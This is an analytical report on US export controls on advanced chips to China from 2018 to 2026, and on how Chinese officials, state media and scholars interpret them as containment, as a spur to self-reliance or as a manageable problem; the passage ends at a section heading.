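# How Chinese Leaders, State Media and Scholars Read US Chip Controls

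## What are the US chip controls, and why does China's reading of them matter?

The US rules known as chip controls restrict the sale to China of advanced computer chips, the machines that make them and related services. Companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to export these goods, and BIS has usually refused. The controls began in 2018 and 2019 as measures against individual Chinese companies. President Joe Biden's administration extended them to China as a whole on 7 October 2022, and the US government has revised them almost every year since, mostly to tighten them but sometimes to loosen them.

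US officials have presented the controls as a limited military security measure. People in China dispute that description to varying degrees and disagree with one another about how to respond. Their views matter beyond the chip trade because, when a leading state uses economic restrictions to slow a rising one, the result depends partly on what people in the rising state think the restrictions are for. A government that sees them as a narrow security rule may complain and adapt, but one that sees them as the start of a long campaign to keep its country weak has reason to prepare for worse.

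### Why chips, and who makes them

Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic more than a trillion trillion times. Ordinary processors are too slow for this. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia first sold for video games, carry out thousands of operations at once. Developers link tens of thousands of GPUs in a data centre to train one model, and they need more to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. A company with fewer or slower chips can still build good models, but it runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers.

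No country makes these chips alone. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, using design software from a handful of suppliers that are mostly American too. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The factories in turn depend on toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, points out that toolmaking is one of the few parts of the industry in which American companies still do advanced manufacturing themselves. (Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, is a critic of the controls.)

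American power over the chain therefore lies mainly in design, software and tools. The foreign direct product rule extends that power to certain goods made abroad. Washington claims authority over these goods if their makers used American technology, even if the goods never enter the United States, so a US rule can stop a Taiwanese factory from filling a Chinese order. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, after US diplomacy.

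Some of these chokepoints, meaning inputs that one side controls and the other cannot replace, are easier to guard than others. As CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains, chipmaking tools are heavy, come in small lots and need expert installation, while factories turn out chips by the million and a smuggler can hide them easily. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

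### From ZTE to the remote access rule

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, after finding that it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not replace its American chips and within weeks stopped its main operations. President Donald Trump intervened, and in July the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million in escrow and new management. In May 2019 the first Trump administration put ZTE's much larger rival Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with US technology. A year later the administration used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

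The October 2022 controls differed from earlier ones because they applied to a country. CSIS, drawing on work by its analyst Gregory Allen, lists three strategic goals behind them: to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, to stop China from making such chips by withholding design tools and equipment, and to stop it from building its own equipment by withholding components. For factories, BIS set the technical thresholds at logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation, a certain density of working memory and 128 layers of storage memory. Triolo objects that nobody in the industry still considered 16/14 nanometres advanced in 2022, when the leading chipmakers were already producing at 7 and 5.

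Nvidia designed slower versions of its chips for China that fell just below the thresholds. In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover those chips and extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Nvidia then designed another model, the H20, to fall below the new thresholds. On 2 December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking tool to the controls, and put about 140 more organisations on the Entity List. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The second Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

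Over the rest of 2025, Washington imposed several new controls and then reversed or suspended them. In April the administration told Nvidia by letter that it now needed licences for the H20. Three months later it assured the company that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In late May BIS sent similar letters to the main suppliers of chip design software, and it withdrew them in early July after trade talks with Beijing. On 30 September it published the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. It would have covered thousands of subsidiaries. In November Washington suspended the rule for a year under the Busan truce, which Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had reached on 30 October. BIS's November 2026 notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls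 for Affiliates*, extends the suspension only to 10 January 2027.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In January BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into regulation, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. To qualify, the exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, and may ship to China no more than half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' operations outside China.

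Few of the chips seem to have arrived. Companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to US House committee data released in November and reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. But a Commerce official testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Part of the reason is that by 2026 the Chinese government was also limiting the flow. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, under a Chinese licensing system. The US allowed each company up to about 100,000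 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Chinese firms had meanwhile turned to data centres in Southeast Asia, which drew Washington's attention. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies are based. The requirement dated from November 2023, but exporters were unsure whether it still applied after Washington shelved the AI Diffusion Rule. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls, but the lawyers Liu consulted for *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new curb.

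Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent time on one in Malaysia. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, limits this access, though it does not make renting itself an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

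"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates just under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, a small installation by 2026 standards. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among sites. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent circumvention of existing limits and, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release.

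### Washington's stated aims

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the fullest explanation of the policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), delivered on 16 September, three weeks before the October 2022 controls. He announced the end of the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the decisive fields and called leadership in each "a national security imperative". He also cited the technology restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could be more than preventive and could impose costs on adversaries.

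In further *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* on 12 October, five days after the controls came out, Sullivan (2022) tied them to nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance. Experts had talked for years of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a narrow set of technologies. Sullivan said "We are now implementing it" and added that chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard. By the following April he was emphasizing reassurance. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade", noted that trade with China had just set a record and promised that controls would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance".

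These statements are compatible in principle, because if chips decide military power, then the largest possible lead in chips is a military aim. But restricting even a short list of goods can have wide effects, and few goods have wider effects than the chips behind all advanced AI, most of which is civilian. In *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, Geoffrey Gertz saw a conflict between the goals of fundamentally changing the balance of technological power and leaving the world economy undisturbed. The controls have also expanded, with more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the control lists since 2022, by Triolo's count.

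Official language has also shifted. The H200 rule of January 2026, which loosened the controls, opens by citing "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and that sentence does not mention a military balance. But according to Triolo, Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, holds that export controls were never meant to preserve American technological dominance. Defenders of tight controls argue that nobody can separate civilian from military computing in advance, so limiting the most capable chips is prudent even at a high commercial cost.

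A Chinese official who wants to show that Washington means to hold back China's growth in general can therefore do so largely by quoting Americans. The record of 2025 and 2026 is harder to fit into that account, because a government bent on denying China computing power would hardly have approved 879,000 advanced chips in six months, whatever happened to them afterwards.

### The Chinese words

Chinese statements about the controls draw on a small stock of terms, and English translations shift their weight in both directions.

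遏制 (*èzhì*) means to check or hold back. It is the standard mainland term for containment, the American Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union, but it is also an everyday verb for curbing inflation or an epidemic. Translating it as "contain" always suggests the Cold War, even where "hold back" would be closer. 围堵 (*wéidǔ*) means to surround and block, as reporters do to a minister leaving a building. It is usually translated as "encirclement", which suggests armies, though Chinese has a separate word for that, 包围 (*bāowéi*). 围堵 does have a strategic sense, however, and in Taiwan it is the ordinary term for Cold War containment.

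"Suppression" is a milder word than the Chinese term it translates, 打压 (*dǎyā*). The Chinese combines "hit" and "press down", and people use it of a boss who keeps a talented junior from rising. The English conveys neither the hitting nor the unfairness. Even more is lost in translating 卡脖子 (*qiǎ bózi*), literally "to grip by the neck". Translators often write "bottleneck" or "chokepoint", terms from engineering and geography that, unlike "stranglehold", don't convey that someone is doing the choking.

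小院高墙 (*xiǎo yuàn gāo qiáng*) is the Chinese translation of Sullivan's phrase "small yard, high fence". It literally means "small courtyard, high wall", so the fence becomes a wall. The "technology blockade" that Sullivan denied is 技术封锁 in Chinese. The word 封锁 can mean a naval blockade, which is an act of war, but also a closed road or a news blackout.

A single harsh noun in an English translation is therefore weak evidence of how hostile the Chinese original was. Several such terms together are stronger evidence, because a speaker who combines 遏制, 围堵 and 打压 is describing a campaign rather than using each word in its everyday sense.

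### Economic prevention and two theories of hostility

Economic prevention is the use of economic restrictions to stop or slow a rival's rise before it becomes more dangerous. It resembles preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. It differs from ordinary sanctions, which the target can get lifted by complying. ZTE, for example, had broken an agreement, and it got its penalty lifted by paying a fine and changing its managers. The October 2022 controls came with no demand that China could meet to have them lifted, because they targeted a capability rather than an act. If Washington wants the largest possible lead, better Chinese behaviour does not change that aim. The label fits Sullivan's September 2022 speech better than his April 2023 one, and it fits least well in 2025, when Washington bargained some controls away.

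Scholars have long disagreed about how such a policy affects the target's intentions. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this dispute in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which compared two models.

The spiral model starts from the fact that no authority above states can protect them, so each must protect itself, and most of what makes one state safer makes another less safe. Psychology makes this worse, because leaders know their own measures are defensive and assume the other side knows it too. When the other side reacts, they take the reaction as proof of aggressive intent and add more measures, which the other side interprets the same way. Applied to chips, the model predicts that Chinese leaders will see each new control as evidence of a general plan against them, discount American assurances, and respond with countermeasures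 and military preparation that they regard as defensive. Hostility should rise after restrictions and fall when Washington eases them, so the model's remedy is reassurance.

In the deterrence model, the danger comes from weakness. An ambitious state tests its rival, and if the rival gives way, it concludes that the rival lacks the strength or will to resist, and demands more. The standard example is Nazi Germany in the 1930s, while the standard example for the spiral model is the outbreak of war in 1914. On this view, Chinese leaders had their aims before any chip controls existed. They will call the controls hostile whatever they privately believe, because complaining risks little and may win concessions. Firm controls should make them more cautious, while a retreat such as the H200 decision should bring new demands. Chip controls fit this model imperfectly, since they take away means more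 than they threaten punishment, but they should still teach Chinese leaders that pressing the United States gains them nothing.

Jervis thought each model described some conflicts. Which one applies depends largely on what the target wants, but the same evidence often fits both models. An angry Chinese speech after a new control may show that the control created hostility, or that it brought existing hostility into the open. Better evidence comes from the order of events, what Chinese officials do even when it hurts them, and what happens when Washington loosens the controls.

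People in China read the controls in three competing ways. Some see them as hostile containment, believing that the United States cannot accept a China of equal strength and is restricting chips to prevent one. Others see them mainly as a push towards self-reliance, harsh but useful proof that China must make for itself whatever a foreign government could withhold. A third group sees them as a manageable problem. In this view, the rules have gaps, impose costs on the American side and face lobbying there, so Chinese companies can work around them and Chinese negotiators can bargain them down.

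## What have Chinese leaders and ministries said, and do they mean it?

Chinese officials describe the chip controls in two main ways. When a reporter asks about a particular US rule, a ministry spokesperson usually accuses Washington of "overstretching" national security and abusing export controls, which is a complaint about trade policy. Xi, speaking about American policy as a whole, has called it containment. Someone who reads only the latest statement can easily mistake a change of speaker or subject for a change in attitude.

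### The quiet October of 2022

The October 2022 controls came out on a Friday, nine days before the Communist Party opened its 20th National Congress, the five-yearly meeting at which Xi took a third term as leader. The first official reaction came the next day from Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman. She accused the United States of abusing export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" and preserve its hegemony in technology, The Independent reported. On Monday a commerce ministry official repeated the charge of hegemony but also said the two sides could solve problems together, according to Liu (2022), in *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*. As proof, the official cited Washington's recent removal of nine Chinese organisations from its "unverified list", which obliges American exporters to go through extra procedures, although Washington had also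 added 31 others.

By the following Friday, Mao was talking mostly about supply chains and did not mention containment. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* (2022), she objected to the "overstretching of the national security concept" and to export controls that "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". She then discussed the harm to the world economy and a supply-chain initiative that China had launched with six other countries.

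ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, called the response surprisingly muted and attributed this partly to timing, since the Congress was by then in session and nobody in China had an interest in drawing attention to a setback for one of the Party's main goals. The newsletter also warned that the quiet might not last. Chinese state media had waited until April 2021 to campaign against foreign companies over statements about Xinjiang made the previous September.

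The Party's documents that autumn were darker in tone than anything the spokespeople said. In his written report to the Congress, which never names the United States, Xi warned that "external attempts to suppress and contain China may escalate at any time". Another passage refers to attempts to "blackmail, contain, blockade, and exert maximum pressure on China", but Xi left it out of the shorter version he read aloud, according to CSIS's *China's 20th Party Congress Report* (2022).

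Some of his colleagues were blunter. In *Policy Continuity with Rhetorical Escalation*, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2022) examines essays by senior officials that the Party's Propaganda Department published as study material for the Congress. Ding Xuexiang, newly promoted to the Party's top committee, wrote of "hostile forces" doing everything possible to block China's rejuvenation. Xie Fuzhan, who headed the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, listed an American turn to full containment among four profound changes in China's surroundings. The Party was teaching its own officials that Washington wanted to contain China, while the ministries were telling foreign reporters that Washington was misusing trade rules.

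### Xi's charge and Qin's warning

On 6 March 2023, during the yearly session of China's legislature and its main political advisory body, Xi met a group of advisers from private business, including Zeng Yuqun, founder of the battery maker CATL. According to CCTV's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), Xi reviewed the five years since the previous Party Congress and said that Western countries led by the United States had carried out 全方位的遏制、围堵、打压 ("all-round containment, encirclement and suppression") against China. He added that this had brought unprecedented and severe challenges to China's development, and that the dangers ahead would only grow.

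The vocabulary was familiar, but it was unusual for Xi to name the United States. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, explain that in public he usually spoke of "certain" countries. He made his harsher remarks about Washington in internal speeches, which subordinates passed on to wider audiences. By China's account, he had used the words "suppression and containment" at his Bali summit with Biden in November 2022. The senior diplomat Wang Yi used them the next month with a visiting American banker.

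The official English version of the March speech left out the accusation, but this may not mean that Beijing was telling Chinese and foreigners different things. The English version keeps Xi's remark that the five years had been momentous, then goes straight to economic growth and the reduction of poverty. The missing passage includes both the charge against the United States and Xi's admission that China had struggled with repeated Covid outbreaks and a weakening economy, so an editor who simply wanted to remove bad news would have made the same cut. The state newspaper China Daily did report the charge in English. In *Xi reaffirms support for private sector*, Xu (2023) reported Xi as saying that Western countries led by the United States "have tried to contain and suppress China". This is softer than the original, because it adds "tried" and drops "all-round" and "encirclement".

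The next morning an American reporter asked the foreign minister, Qin Gang, whether a healthy relationship was still possible. Qin answered that Washington's "competition" was really containment and suppression in every respect, according to the bilingual transcript, *秦刚外长记者会全文在这里!(中英文)* (Qin, 2023). He compared the United States to a runner who keeps trying to trip a rival. He said American talk of "guardrails" meant that China must not answer back when attacked, and that if Washington did not hit the brake, "there will surely be conflict and confrontation". The English is again milder than the Chinese. Qin called the competition 你死我活, literally "you die, I live", but the transcript translates this as "zero-sum". In the Chinese, the runner even wants to put the rival in the Paralympics.

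State Department spokesman Ned Price denied Xi's accusation of containment the same day, saying, "This is not about containing China" (quoted in McDonald 2023, *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy*).

Neither Xi's sentence nor Qin's answer mentioned chips. Xi was describing five years that included a trade war, the restrictions on Huawei and repeated quarrels over Taiwan. Qin was answering a general question about US-China relations, a month after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon. Both statements show how Chinese leaders described American policy in general, but Xi's conversations with Biden are better evidence on chips in particular.

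### What Xi told Biden

When Xi and Biden met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, Xi complained about export controls, investment screening and sanctions together, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). He said that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development" and to deprive the Chinese people of their right to development, and he asked Biden to lift the sanctions. The readout also includes Biden's reply that the United States "does not seek to contain or suppress China's development".

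A readout shows only what a government wants people to know about a meeting, but an American account supports this one. The Intersection (2023), an Indian column, quotes the New York Times journalist David Sanger as reporting that Xi's "longest and loudest protests" concerned the fastest computer chips. The official English wording of the protest varies. In another account of Xi's position, China's Foreign Ministry wrote that stifling China's technology was a move to "curb" its development, while the readout used "contain". The Chinese verb was almost certainly 遏制 both times.

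Xi went further in a phone call with Biden on 2 April 2024. Pekingnology's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone* (2024) reproduces both governments' summaries. In the Chinese summary, Xi said that Washington kept adding Chinese organisations to its sanctions lists and that this was "creating risks", a play on the American term "de-risking". He said China was "not going to sit back and watch" if the United States was determined to contain its high-tech development. He had used almost the same phrase earlier in the call about outside support for Taiwan's independence. The Chinese summary again reports Biden promising that he did not want to curtail China's development. The White House summary contains no such promise, and reports Biden saying that he would keep American technology from being used against American security, "without unduly limiting trade and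 investment".

Xi made his broadest charge at his last meeting with Biden, in Lima on 16 November 2024. In 2023 he had spoken of containing China's development, and in the spring of 2024 of containing its high-tech development. In Lima, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), he called "containing China" itself "unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail". He said that a "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should build. He also combined the two official complaints in one sentence, saying that countries should not overstretch national security, and certainly should not use it to justify "malicious moves to constrain and contain other countries". On this account, countries overstretch national security as an excuse for containment. A spokesperson who complains only of overstretching may therefore also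 believe that the purpose is containment, without saying so.

At Lima, Xi also listed four red lines that Washington must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. The ministry dates the list to the Bali summit of 2022 in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), and puts Xi's remarks on the right to development under the heading of American suppression of China's trade and technology. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) takes that right to mean, in practice, access to the technology China needs for semiconductors and AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's Four Red Lines* suggests Xi was setting terms for the incoming Trump administration. If so, the red line on development was at least as much a bargaining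 position as a limit that would trigger a severe response if crossed. BIS tightened the chip controls again sixteen days after the Lima meeting, and China retaliated with trade measures rather than anything like the military exercises it has staged over Taiwan.

### Did the language soften after Busan?

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets out formal government positions in white papers, and it issued two relevant ones in the spring of 2025. The first, on trade, came out in April and counted export controls as part of the economic pressure that Washington had increased since the two countries' 2020 trade agreement. The second, on national security, accused anti-China forces in the West of trying to encircle, suppress and contain the country. It came out on 12 May, the day the two governments announced a tariff truce in Geneva, so the harsh language evidently did not stop the Chinese government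 from making a deal.

Xi was much warmer at Busan in October 2025, when he told Trump that China's development went hand in hand with making America great again. Qin had used the same slogan in 2023 to say that containment and suppression would not make America great. But opening remarks made on camera at a summit are weak evidence of settled opinion.

On 4 June 2026, after BIS confirmed that its licence rules covered Chinese companies' operations abroad, the commerce ministry spokeswoman He Yongqian complained of repeated "abuse" of export controls and of "discriminatory measures". She mentioned neither containment nor retaliation in the remarks reported in Xinhua's *U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). On 12 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought Nvidia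 H200 chips despite the controls. Mao said she did not know about the case. According to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), she called China's position "consistent" and described it in the terms used in 2022, as opposition to overstretching the concept of national security and to unjustified suppression.

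Both ministries responded more sharply to the remote access rule on 17 November, the day after Washington announced it. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", using the usual Chinese term for American law applied abroad. He said it ran counter to "the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry's statement, reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), invoked the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", asked Washington to return to consultation, and promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way".

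Set side by side, the statements differ more by speaker and subject than by date.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Main charge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Both ministries, on the new chip controls | Hegemony, overstretching, abuse of export controls |
| October 2022 | Xi, written report to the Party | Unnamed outsiders "suppress and contain" China |
| March 2023 | Xi, to Chinese business advisers | US-led containment, encirclement and suppression |
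| March 2023 | Qin, on relations with the US | Containment and suppression, with a risk of conflict |
| October 2023 | Commerce ministry, on tighter chip controls | Overstretching, "unilateral bullying" |
| 2023 to 2024 | Xi, to Biden | Containment of China's development, then of China |
| June 2026 | Commerce ministry, on BIS guidance | Abuse of export controls, discrimination |
| November 2026 | Both ministries, on the remote access rule | Overstretching, economic coercion, breach of consensus |

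The ministry's October 2023 wording, as reported in Business Today's *China Accuses US of Abusing Export Control on Semiconductors* (2023), is close to what it published three years later, after the truce. The pattern has exceptions, since foreign ministry spokespeople have also spoken of containment at times, as Wong and colleagues note. Still, comparing Xi's speech of March 2023 with the ministries' statements of November 2026 would suggest a softening that mostly reflects the choice of texts. When the ministries' statements are compared with each other, their core complaint has hardly changed, and in one respect it has hardened. In October 2022 the commerce ministry told Washington to abandon its practices and treat companies fairly, while in November 2026 it threatened to retaliate.

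The appeal to the two leaders' consensus does suggest a different diagnosis. It presents the remote access rule as a breach of a bargain, which Trump could repair, and blames whoever wrote the rule. A government sure that American promises were worthless would gain less from citing one. But China gives up nothing by making this argument, and was making it before the truce. In April 2024 Xi was already pressing Biden to honour what they had agreed in San Francisco.

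### Who is speaking, and to whom

Foreign reporters often write that "China" has said something when the speaker was a newspaper columnist. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and the scholar Michael Swaine developed a ranking that helps to avoid this mistake. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) summarises the ranking, which bases a statement's authority on its issuer's place in the official hierarchy. Leaders' speeches and formal ministry statements rank highest. An editorial in the People's Daily also ranks high, because it represents the paper and so the Party's Central Committee, which owns it. Commentaries under collective pen names such as "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre", rank below editorials. Swaine first called these commentaries quasi-authoritative and later moved them down. Articles by individual scholars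 rank lower still, and nothing in the Global Times, a commercial tabloid, is authoritative in itself.

The ranking applies to the speaker, not the outlet. When the Global Times prints a commerce ministry statement word for word, the statement has the ministry's authority. A spokesperson's reply at a daily briefing is harder to rank. It is official and commits the ministry, but it is usually a prepared answer to whatever a reporter asks.

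The scale also matters for threats. In crises from Korea in 1950 to the border war with Vietnam in 1979, Beijing escalated through official protests, authoritative press comment and leaders' statements before it used force. By that standard, a threat from Xi, such as his April 2024 warning that China would not "sit back and watch", should count for more than the same threat from a spokesperson.

Chinese officials and commentators generally repeat one basic message, but The Diplomat's *China-US Policy Signaling and Perceptions* (2025) describes an exception. In July 2022 Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, tweeted that China's military would be justified in stopping American politician Nancy Pelosi's plane from landing in Taipei. Even the researchers' Chinese interviewees disagreed over whether the tweet was an authoritative signal. One useful check is whether official bodies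 repeat the message. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) applied this check to Hu's earlier threats against Australia, found that government and other media had not amplified them, and treated them as his own initiative.

Exact wording matters in authoritative texts because the Party announces collective judgements in fixed formulas called *tifa* (提法). Howard Wang, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explains in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) that leaders argue over these formulas in internal channels and publish them once they have at least the appearance of agreement. Lower officials then show loyalty by repeating them verbatim. Xi's three-part phrase of March 2023 does not quite fit this pattern, because Qin kept "all-round" but dropped "encirclement" when he spoke the next day. The Congress report, Wang Yi's remarks of December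 2022 and Qin's remarks all used the pair 遏制 and 打压, containment and suppression. That pair looks like the Party's settled judgement, while "encirclement" looks like an emphasis Xi added on the day.

Wang warns against inferring much from how often a word occurs in one speech, and the 2022 Party Congress report illustrates the risk. CSIS counted 91 uses of "security", up from 54 in 2017, and concluded that the Party was turning towards national security. Pei also counted 91, but traced much of the increase in the phrase "national security" to one new section and found that its policies had been public for years.

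### Reasons to exaggerate, and reasons to keep quiet

Xi had an obvious motive to blame foreigners in March 2023. China's economy had grown by only 3% in 2022, against a target of about 5.5%, after harsh Covid lockdowns and a crackdown on technology companies. "It's either take the blame or shift it," the analyst Shirley Martey Hargis told Wong and colleagues. Pei adds that an external threat helps justify long, highly centralised rule such as Xi's. Anger can also substitute for action. *China's Rage Machine*, an opinion piece by Yu from April 2026, called Chinese official outrage "a symptom of constraint", something Beijing turns to when it can do little else.

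Officials also have reasons to hide alarm. If they admit that a control hurts, Washington learns which controls work, investors take fright, and nationalists may demand a response. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that early, unofficial commentary can reveal such pressure on the government, but that the government is allowing the pressure to exist. The calm of October 2022 therefore fits two explanations equally well: Chinese leaders thought the controls were minor, or the controls were a serious blow that came at a bad moment.

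Given these conflicting motives, some scholars doubt that public statements reveal much. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to argue that China's aims are limited and mostly inward-looking. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) replied in the same journal with *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*. One criticism, which appears in ChinaMed (2026), is that Beijing takes more risks as it grows stronger, even if its stated aims stay the same. On the other side, Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* objects that dismissing China's peaceful statements as propaganda discards half the evidence.

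Any rule for judging whether Chinese leaders mean what they say has to cover both accusations and assurances. In the San Francisco readout, Xi accused the United States of containment and also said that China had no plan to "surpass or unseat" it. Anyone, American hawk or dove, who believes one statement and dismisses the other needs evidence from outside the readout.

### Testing the March 2023 speech

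The best evidence available to outsiders is whatever would be damaging or pointless to fake. This includes speeches and study texts for the Party's own officials, since a leader gains little by misleading the people who must carry out the policy, though leaders also use these texts to rally and discipline officials. It also includes budgets and the losses a government accepts to act on its stated beliefs. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about Taiwan, that officials' statements on unification prove less than signs that the government has put unification ahead of other goals.

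The March speech is clearly authoritative, since Xi gave it himself, state media published it in Chinese, and it names the United States. The audience makes it harder to judge whether he meant what he said. Xi was trying to restore the confidence of private business, and telling entrepreneurs that the West is encircling their country is an odd way to do that, although it did give them someone other than Xi to blame for a bad year.

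But the blame motive does not explain why Xi spent so much of his time with Biden on chips eight months later, or why the Party was already describing American policy as containment in study material for its own officials. Shi Yinhong, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, told McDonald that Xi and Qin had spoken in a "dramatic way" but that the essence was "China's long-term stance". Xi probably meant the charge and chose a convenient moment to make it in public.

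The Chinese government's spending and its limits on chip purchases suggest that it really fears depending on American supply. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. By 2026 it was also limiting Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though these were better than most of what the companies could buy at home. But the government could have done all this without believing that Washington wants to keep China down. It could simply think that American policy is erratic, or want to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition. The first phase of the fund dates from 2014, well before any of the chip controls.

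Chinese leaders' belief that the United States wanted to contain China did not rule out working with it. Xi said at Lima that the two governments had restarted or established more than twenty channels of communication during Biden's term. Drew Thompson, a scholar in Singapore, told McDonald that Chinese leaders saw the United States as a hegemon bent on undermining the Party, but could "just as easily" come to see it as a partner if their interests changed.

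The order of events also makes the speech weaker evidence about chips. The Congress report, which warned about containment, appeared nine days after the October 2022 controls, but the Party had been drafting it for months. According to Pei, Xi reportedly told the drafters in mid-May to "accentuate the fighting spirit". The Party was therefore preparing the harsher line well before Washington restricted chips for China as a whole. The new controls probably confirmed a view Xi already held, though by then the United States had been restricting Huawei for more than three years.

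## Why do many Chinese scholars call the controls containment?

Some Chinese scholars, like the Party, were calling American policy containment before the October 2022 controls. In September 2022 Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan University in Shanghai finished a study of US chip policy titled "From 'Prevention' to 'Containment'". ("Prevention" here presumably means guarding against a risk, not economic prevention as explained earlier.) ChinaTalk published long extracts in English that autumn. In them, Shen and Mo argue that Washington keeps adding restrictions because of American officials' state of mind.

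Shen is a professor of international politics with almost two million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. He has written about how the FBI interrogated him and the United States revoked his visa in 2018. Mo was then a doctoral student. Their study came from a leading university think tank but is not a statement of government policy.

### Anxiety and relief

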